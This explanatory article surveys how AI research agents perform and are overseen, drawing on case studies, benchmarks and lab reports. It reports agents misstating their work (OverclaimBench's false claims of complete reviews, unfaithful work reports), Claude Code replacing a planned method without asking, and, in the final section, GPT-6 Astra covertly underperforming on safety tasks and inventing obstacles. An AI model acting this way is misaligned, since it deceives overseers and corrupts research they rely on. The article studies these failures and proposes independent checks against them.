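The fourth project may have succeeded mainly because it was easier. Trehan and Chopra chose it because it avoided the technical complexity of the others. It required collecting and analysing model outputs, while the two world-model projects required new training methods.

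### Where people stepped in

| Stage | What people did |
|---|---|
| Choosing ideas | Set the research areas, consulted the authors of the source papers on the first three ideas, and picked the fourth idea for its feasibility |
| Planning | Approved the experimental plans |
| Running experiments | Gave the coding agent extra instructions and access credentials, and ended most failed experiments themselves instead of leaving this to the revision module |
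| Evaluating results | Found faulty outputs and weak statistics in AS-1 that the system had not flagged |
| Writing | Removed unhelpful charts and edited the text with Claude Code in two rounds, one of them to tone down its claims |
| Between attempts | Redesigned the pipeline, for example by testing several hypotheses per idea instead of one |

On the conference's checklist, Trehan and Chopra rated the design, execution and writing of AS-1 as at least 95% done by AI. They described the human part as supplying credentials for the experiments, and doing a "sanity check" and minor copy-editing for the writing. This understates the human role described in the rest of their paper. A person may have needed only minutes to spot the faulty outputs, but without that check the paper could have reported meaningless results, so the share of work done by AI is a poor measure of a system's autonomy.

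Consulting experts made surprisingly little difference. An expert who had worked on the papers behind WM-2 had already tried something similar and warned that it can lose the fine detail needed for control. Another expert warned about how much computing WM-1 needs, but the plan didn't address the problem and relied on six hours on one graphics processor being enough. Trehan and Chopra don't say whether the modules were given these comments, but expert advice is of little use unless it reaches the plan.

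### An outdated library that kept coming back

MARL-1 needed a program that simulates the card game Hanabi. The coding agent's instructions were to search for the most recent version of the library, but it installed `hanabi-learning-env`, a well-known DeepMind library that is no longer maintained, without searching. This failed repeatedly, and the agent was told to use an alternative. But when an error unrelated to the import came up, the agent blamed the new library and switched back to the old one.

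Claude Code made a similar mistake with Modal. It kept using an outdated command for making local files available, even though it had updated documentation and explicit instructions.

Trehan and Chopra conclude that coding agents need internet access to fetch current information. But retrieval alone would probably not have prevented either mistake, because the agent already had the documentation for Modal, and with Hanabi it undid a correct import. Trehan and Chopra also tried supplying library documentation only when the coding began, but after an error the agent still tended to go back to the versions it remembered. Cipollone and colleagues worried about outdated calls that still run, so that no error prompts the agent to check. In these two cases there were many errors, but the agent treated them as support for its existing assumptions.

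A diagnostic tool would have been more likely to help. The agent hypothesized that the new library caused the error but never tested this. A short script that imported the library and played one turn would have shown whether the library worked. The harness could also have pinned the library's version and blocked changes to it.

Asking a person would have added little, because a person had already given the answer. An agent that is sure it knows the cause also has no reason to ask. Requiring a person to approve every switch to a different library would work better, because it doesn't depend on the agent having doubts.

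The project might have failed even with the right library. Trehan and Chopra had asked for all the code in a single file, and the agent responded by simplifying the experiment. In its notes on one run, the agent called the result a "quick and safe MVP-skeleton implementation" (MVP stands for minimum viable product).

### A new method after a timeout

WM-1 combined two techniques. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after an action, and a tree search uses such predictions to compare many possible sequences of actions. The plan was to train the two together, so that the world model would become most accurate where accuracy mattered for planning. The experiment went wrong as follows:

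1. The planner was built to handle one situation at a time, but the training code sent it whole batches. This caused errors and multiplied the amount of computation.
2. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and the runs hit Modal's time limit.
3. Claude Code rewrote the training script. It dropped the tree search in favour of an actor-critic method, a standard approach in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are.
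4. The evaluation module noticed that the code no longer matched the method's name and recommended documenting the change.
5. On the test, a small grid world called FrozenLake, both the new method and the baseline (the existing method used for comparison) avoided every catastrophe. The result therefore showed nothing about which was better.

Retrieval would have helped only a little, because the agent's plan already described the method. Modal's documentation might have explained how to continue a run after the time limit, but at that speed the full training would have taken more than 100 hours.

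Timing a few training steps before the full run would have been much more useful, because it would have shown that the run needed to be at least 17 times faster to finish within six hours. A profiler, which measures where a program spends its time, could then have shown how much of the delay came from the batches and whether fixing them would be enough.

This was also a good moment to ask a person. The agent could see that the plan was failing. It could have been fixed by repairing the planner, trying a smaller problem, paying for more computing time or giving up the tree search, and these options led to different studies. Only the researchers could decide whether the study was still worth doing without the tree search. But Claude Code seems to have treated the timeout as a programming problem, so a general instruction to ask when the task is unclear might not have led to a question. A specific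 rule to ask before replacing the method named in the hypothesis might have led to one.

The baseline already had a perfect score on FrozenLake, so no method could have beaten it in this test, and neither the measurement nor the question would have changed that. Running the baseline first would have revealed the problem before anybody built the new method.

Trehan and Chopra diagnosed these failures after the fact, from only four ideas. They changed the pipeline as they went and did not run controlled comparisons, so their paper can't show how common the failures are or which remedies work. The models also date from 2025.

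### Do checkpoints lead to better papers?

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system, lets users choose whether to stay involved. A person supplies a research idea, and agents with roles such as PhD student and postdoc then review the literature, run experiments and write a report. In autonomous mode, the person has no further involvement. In co-pilot mode, the person reviews the result of each step and either approves it or has the agents repeat the step with notes.

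Ten PhD students rated autonomous papers on five questions, such as whether image-recognition models of two kinds differ in their sensitivity to noise. Other researchers then guided the system through papers of their own, which outside researchers rated. The table compares papers written with the same main model, o1-mini:

| Criterion | Autonomous | Co-pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.3 | 2.75 |
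| Soundness (out of 4) | 1.7 | 2.38 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 2.1 | 2.63 |
| Presentation (out of 4) | 2.4 | 2.88 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2.2 | 2.25 |
| Contribution (out of 4) | 2.2 | 2.13 |
| Overall (out of 10) | 3.8 | 4.38 |

Schmidgall and colleagues conclude that human feedback significantly improves the research. The guided papers do look sounder and clearer, but hardly more important, and they still score well below 5.85, the average for accepted papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The evidence is also thin. Each researcher guided one paper on a set question and one on a topic of their own, and the average scores for each kind are all multiples of a quarter, which suggests that only four researchers took part. The guided and autonomous papers also differ in subject, because half of the guided papers were on the researchers' own topics.

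In another set of ratings, however, experiments scored lower when researchers guided the agents. Those researchers gave the experiments 2.4 out of 5, whereas outside students had given 3.2 to those in the autonomous papers by the same model. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of getting the agents to do exactly what the researchers had in mind. The researchers may also have judged more harshly because they had a particular experiment in mind.

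Co-pilot mode doesn't test whether an agent knows when to ask, because a person checks every step whether or not the agent is in doubt. The checks are still useful because the agents used AI reviews to decide whether a report needed more work. AI reviewers of this kind gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, higher than a typical accepted NeurIPS paper scores, while human reviewers gave them 3.8.

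### One success in fifteen runs

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built *ResearchGym* to measure agents' results, because ratings of papers are subjective. The benchmark, released in February 2026, uses five prominent machine-learning papers from 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code but kept the data, the scoring program and the baselines. The agent had to come up with its own method and beat the best baseline. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to a different dataset or setting.

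An agent running on GPT-5 attempted each task three times, with 12 hours and $10 per run. It could search the web, but not for the papers themselves. The table shows scores on each task's main sub-task as a fraction of the published solution's score. The baseline figures are calculated from the scores in the paper.

| Task | Best baseline | GPT-5, average | GPT-5, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
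| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Matching pictures and text | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.96 | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Reusing past experience in trial-and-error learning | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.34 |

The agent beat the best baseline in only one of 15 runs, and on average it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. With so few runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 30%. The agent would have done better by submitting the baseline it was given, even where its best scores of 0.94 and 0.96 seem close to the published solutions.

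The one successful run beat the published solution on only one of two measures. It scored 0.589 on the first, compared with 0.463 for the published solution and 0.448 for the baseline. On the second it scored 0.525, below both the published solution's 0.602 and the baseline's 0.573. The reported 11.5% improvement over the baseline is the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss. The result is still impressive because the agent found a different method from the one in the paper. In this run, unlike most others, the agent kept track of its results, made changes deliberately and recovered from errors without repeating work.

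Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the agent a short description of each published method to find out whether it lacked ideas or had trouble carrying them out. Its results still fell short of the baselines. In the task on reusing past experience, the agent described the method correctly, but the part of its program meant to generate training data never produced any, and its score was about 2% of the published one. The researchers conclude that carrying out the research is a bigger obstacle than having the idea. The description did help with the materials-science text, where the score rose to 0.83 from a previous best of 0.49, so the choice of idea mattered too.

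Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours, and giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 brought no improvement.

### Logs that stopped moving

Some of the lost time came from agents that misjudged whether an experiment was still running. In one case, Claude Code started a training run that crashed, and the log file stopped changing at 12:57. Claude Code checked the file at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and remarked that the time was stuck, but it guessed that the program's output was delayed and kept waiting.

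Another agent made the opposite mistake. It started three jobs in parallel and concluded from their empty logs that the jobs had failed. It cancelled all three after 52 minutes without checking whether they were working.

An unchanged log fits both explanations, so reading it again doesn't help. The agent needs an observation that distinguishes them, such as which line of code the program is executing or whether its count of completed steps is rising. The agents mostly checked whether the process existed and the graphics processor was busy, but both can be true of a program stuck in an endless loop. A debugger that can attach to a running program would have helped, as would a rule that training code must record its progress every few minutes.

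### Scores from later models

Garikaparthi and colleagues also tested two commercial agents with twice the time and money. Codex, running on GPT-5.2-Codex, averaged 0.62 on the main sub-tasks and completed 63% of all sub-tasks. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.24 and completed 43%. One of Claude Code's results didn't count because it combined the best scores from two incompatible versions of its method. Both agents came close to the baseline on learning new categories, but neither matched the score of a published solution on any task.

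The result of one success in 15 runs comes from GPT-5, a model from 2025, and probably underestimates what current agents can do. Scores for newer models on these five tasks don't seem to be available.

Later models have had mixed results on other benchmarks. *ResearchClawBench* (June 2026) tests whether agents can rediscover published findings in ten scientific fields. Claude Code had the highest average score, at only 21.5, and came first on just 12 of 40 tasks. In *Beyond Final Scores* (August 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.74 over three runs of long AI research and development tasks, and its best runs averaged 0.79. That gap of 0.05 is far smaller than GPT-5's gap of 0.37 in *ResearchGym*. The later model may be more consistent, although the tasks also differ.

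In the same comparison, the strongest and weakest models were 0.24 apart on average but only 0.12 apart in their best runs, so running a weaker agent several times and keeping the best result can make up for much of its unreliability. This works when a program can score the results, as in these benchmarks. A study of software faults has no such score because the right answer isn't known in advance, so a researcher who got three different results would not know which one to keep.

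### Files that agents never opened

Researchers who can't score the result have to rely more on the agent's account of what it did. Trehan and Chopra found that their evaluation module overlooked failures when it read the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how far such reports can be trusted.

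Their test, OverclaimBench, has five tasks in which an agent must review a collection of files. In one task the agent checks a set of mathematical proofs, and in another it looks for security problems in a billing service. All the files fit into the models' context windows, so no agent had to skip any for lack of space. Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each collection and asked the agents to explain what their review had covered. They compared these explanations with the record of tool calls. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file.

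Twelve models made 1,140 runs in total:

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

The agents left files unopened in about two thirds of runs, and in 80% of those runs their reports were misleading. Claude Fable 5 did best at opening files, but it opened all of them in only 47 of 100 runs. Claude Opus 5 was the most honest about gaps, yet 59% of its incomplete reviews were misleading, compared with 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

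Opening every file did not guarantee a thorough review, and only 19% of runs covered every distinct line. Agents reported 83% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 2% when they hadn't. This explains why agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed more defects than those that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their reviews were incomplete missed the most, but their users knew that the agents might have missed something.

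Requiring agents to share the work with sub-agents raised the number of complete reviews, but it didn't make the agents more likely to disclose gaps in the reviews that were still incomplete. Depending on the model, they failed to do so in 83% to 100% of those reviews.

These rates don't necessarily apply to every task. Smyth and colleagues made the collections demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the problem. Five tasks are also a small sample. The rates depend partly on a language model's judgment of what each report claimed, although the count of opened files came directly from the tool calls.

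### What unread items do to a study

In a study that counts things, an undisclosed gap in what was read is worse than a small sample. Suppose 100 of the 684 issues in Quan and colleagues' study, or 14.6%, concern memory. (All the numbers in this example except 684 are invented.) An agent searches for words like "memory" and "leak", opens 400 issues, and finds 90 of the 100. It reports that it read every issue and that 22.5% of them concern memory. That figure is too high because the agent's search was more likely to find issues about memory than other issues.

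If the agent had reported leaving 284 issues unread, a researcher could have calculated that the true number was between 90 and 374, or 13% to 55%. That range is too wide to be useful, but it would have shown that someone needed to read the rest. A random sample of 400 would have given a good estimate, but an agent that chooses its own files rarely draws one.

Rare causes are especially easy to miss. An agent that never opened the third-party libraries' issues would find none of the faults caused by a need for a different version of TensorFlow.js, and could report that this cause didn't exist.

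The harness can prevent most of this without relying on the agent's honesty. It can compare the list of assigned items with those that appeared in the agent's context, much as Smyth and colleagues did, and send back any that are missing. For labelling, a simpler method is to give the model one issue at a time, as Yu and colleagues did. This guarantees that the text reaches the model, but the model may still overlook parts of it.

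False reports also take time to resolve once someone discovers them. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Zhang, 2026) examined real conversations in which an agent had admitted to a false report. The most common kind overstated how well a task had gone. Sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and almost 13 minutes.

If nobody catches a mistake, later steps build on it. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the one before. The agents completed 95% of the requests when they received them separately, but 51% when they received them in chains. They usually declared a request finished once their own tests passed, and when asked whether code was correct, they were right only 53% of the time. Completion rose to 59% when the agents received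 a single message that their last result was wrong and had one attempt to repair it. They couldn't have asked for that message, because they didn't know they had made a mistake, so a person or an independent test has to check the work at fixed points, whether or not the agent reports a problem.

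## Research agents at work inside AI laboratories

Researchers in a laboratory choose what to delegate to agents and can step in when the work goes wrong, whereas a benchmark gives every agent the same tasks. OpenAI described how its staff use coding agents in two reports, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026).

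Much of this work happens while nobody is watching. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The same article reports that more than two thirds of researchers typically had four or more agents running at once at the busiest point of the day. With 5.7 agent workdays to oversee, a researcher who spent all eight hours supervising could give each hour of agent work only about ten minutes. Researchers therefore depend heavily on what the agents report and ask.

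In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Spread over 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent work, that is about $50 an hour, so an agent that misreads an instruction and runs overnight can waste several hundred dollars.

### What OpenAI means by a research intern

In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would also work under human supervision.

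OpenAI's definition does not set a success rate. In October, agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours without help, and tasks of several days are presumably harder. The definition also calls the work "well-defined", which means somebody has already chosen the question, the data and the measure of success. The intern therefore has little need to recognise ambiguous cases, the third ability on Yu and colleagues' list.

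People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results deserve more work, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The agents' output reflects this division of labour. OpenAI sorted it by phase of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI. Code was the largest category in January. By August every category had grown, including technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny part of the total. Researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves, so this doesn't show that agents plan badly.

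As agents have given more technical help, they seem to be finding answers that researchers used to get from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the traffic. The report doesn't describe where the agents find their answers.

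### How OpenAI judged success

The September report measures success on real requests from researchers, a term that covers everyone in the research organisation, including engineers and project managers. The method works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI takes records of researchers' sessions with coding agents.
2. It estimates how long a person would need for each task and groups the tasks by that time.
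3. Another AI agent, the classifier, looks for evidence of how each task turned out and judges whether the agent succeeded.
4. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It also drops any point on its success chart that rests on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

The times are estimates, because no person did the same tasks for comparison. In the September report, OpenAI doesn't explain how it selected the sessions or give an error rate for the classifier.

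OpenAI updated the method for the November report, so the two sets of figures may not be comparable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates of success without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeed more often with help. According to the September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months. If that also held for March alone, an unaided success rate of 13% would mean that at least 26% of tasks of that length succeeded, with or without help.

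An intervention can be a researcher correcting a mistake they noticed or answering the agent's question. If OpenAI counts answers as interventions, the unaided rate includes successes that follow a correct guess but excludes those that follow a good question, so a higher rate is not always better.

### Monitoring a run and writing serving code

Success rates varied widely by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, which runs a finished model for users.

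One likely reason is that monitoring mostly requires reading logs and measurements, without changing anything. Serving code has to fit into a large system and stay fast under heavy use, so a small mistake can make it fail or slow it down. But monitoring tasks may also be easier to pass. If 70% of checks find a healthy run, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 70% of the time and misses every fault. Judging how useful the agents are as monitors would require knowing what share of the real problems they caught.

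### Changes in what people delegate

The unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, but OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The following formula shows how much this could matter if researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code:

overall success = s × 0.79 + (1 − s) × 0.25

If the share of monitoring tasks rose from 30% to 73%, overall success would rise from 41% to 64% without any improvement in the agents. This gain of 23 percentage points is the same as the reported one.

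A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, so the agents probably got better. But the September report shows more use of agents for monitoring, which may have contributed to the rise. Researchers also learn which requests agents handle well and how to word them.

Delegation can also shift toward harder work as people come to trust agents more. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task of more than eight estimated human hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. These users were customers, not OpenAI's researchers. If the researchers' tasks also became harder within each time band, the reported rates understate the agents' improvement. OpenAI could separate changes in task difficulty from changes in agent ability by saving a sample of tasks from March, with the code as it stood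 then, and giving them to the newest agents.

### Tasks with no known outcome

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can also make the reported success rate misleading. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks and the classifier can't determine the outcome of 40. If 30 of the other 60 succeeded, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

The missing tasks are probably not typical. A classifier can easily determine whether a program passes its tests, but not whether an agent chose a worthwhile experiment. The results may therefore reflect coding more than research judgement. Failures may also go unrecorded when a researcher gives up on a poor answer and closes the session.

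OpenAI's staff still find the agents valuable. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. But The Rundown AI reports that, in interviews, researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped to produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

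### Grading agents as employees

Epoch AI tested research judgement more directly by giving models tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff graded the results against a rubric of the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. The score is the percentage of requirements met, and Epoch would hand over a task only at 100%.

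In November 2026, Hong reported hand-graded results for six recent models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

An average of 82% is compatible with no finished tasks at all. If a task has 20 requirements and an agent has an 82% chance of meeting each one independently, it meets all of them with a probability of

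0.82²⁰ ≈ 0.02

or about one time in 50. Even at 95% per requirement, it would complete only 36% of such tasks. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why an agent can be very helpful and still need somebody to correct nearly everything it produces.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Self-review is therefore a weak remedy, because an agent that overrates its first attempt has little reason to try again.

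In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as an important result about the models' abilities. It could have tested that explanation by repeating a few of the empty runs with a higher limit.

Epoch's results are compatible with OpenAI's. A researcher who wants a working script can count a task as a success even if the code is untidy, whereas Epoch judges whether the output is as good as an employee's. Epoch also used few tasks and left out some work that agents already do well. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

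### Questions from the agent and interruptions from the user

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how often Claude Code asked for help, which OpenAI's success rates don't show. It uses about 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. In most of these sessions, customers were doing software work, not research inside a laboratory.

Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more often as complexity rose, but its questions increased faster. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, though it warns that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Nobody knows how many of the sessions needed a clarifying question, so the result can't be compared directly with the ask rates in controlled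 experiments.

Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions behind them. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. But experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. They seem to have switched from checking every action to watching for trouble. They may also have given the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

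Claude sorted the reasons for both kinds of stop. The most common were:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
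| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague request, although some of its stops for a choice between approaches probably came from unclear instructions too. Another 33% were to get test results, diagnostic information or access. Better tools and permissions could remove some of these questions, so the user could focus more on those only a person can answer.

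Users most often interrupted to supply context or corrections that the agent lacked (32% of interruptions), which suggests that it also failed to ask when it should have. The agent could have looked up some of this information and asked for other parts, but the data don't separate the two.

Among Anthropic staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged whether these tasks succeeded, and staff may have changed which tasks they chose, as at OpenAI.

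According to later Anthropic data reported by The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one case, it diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This was a sensible time to ask, because Claude had already gathered the evidence the engineer needed and had not yet changed the live system.

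### Reservations that go unreported

An agent may also understand what a researcher wants but have reservations about doing it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

OpenAI gave its models matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap. Because the tasks were matched, a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain Astra's gap.

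The drop was associated with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning. Some tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, gave grounds for doubt, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for successful outputs, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

If an agent refuses a task, the researcher can give it to a person or another model. An agent that covertly does the task poorly can do more damage, because its results look like evidence. Suppose an agent has to test whether a new monitoring method works better than an old one, and puts less effort into the new one because it has reservations about the task. The new method scores lower, and the researcher abandons it without learning that the comparison was unfair.

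An agent therefore has to report its reservations as well as its uncertainties. If it doesn't know which column to predict, the researcher can tell it, but if it objects to the purpose of an experiment, the researcher may need to explain the safeguards, change the task or assign the task to someone else. A harness could let the agent decline part of a task and require the final report to list anything it left undone and why.

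Such a list would help only if the agent filled it in honestly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the poor work. Somebody has to compare the agent's account with independent evidence, as with the unopened files in OverclaimBench. A laboratory could regularly mix in tasks with known solutions, describe the same task in different ways, and check whether the quality of the work changes with the description.
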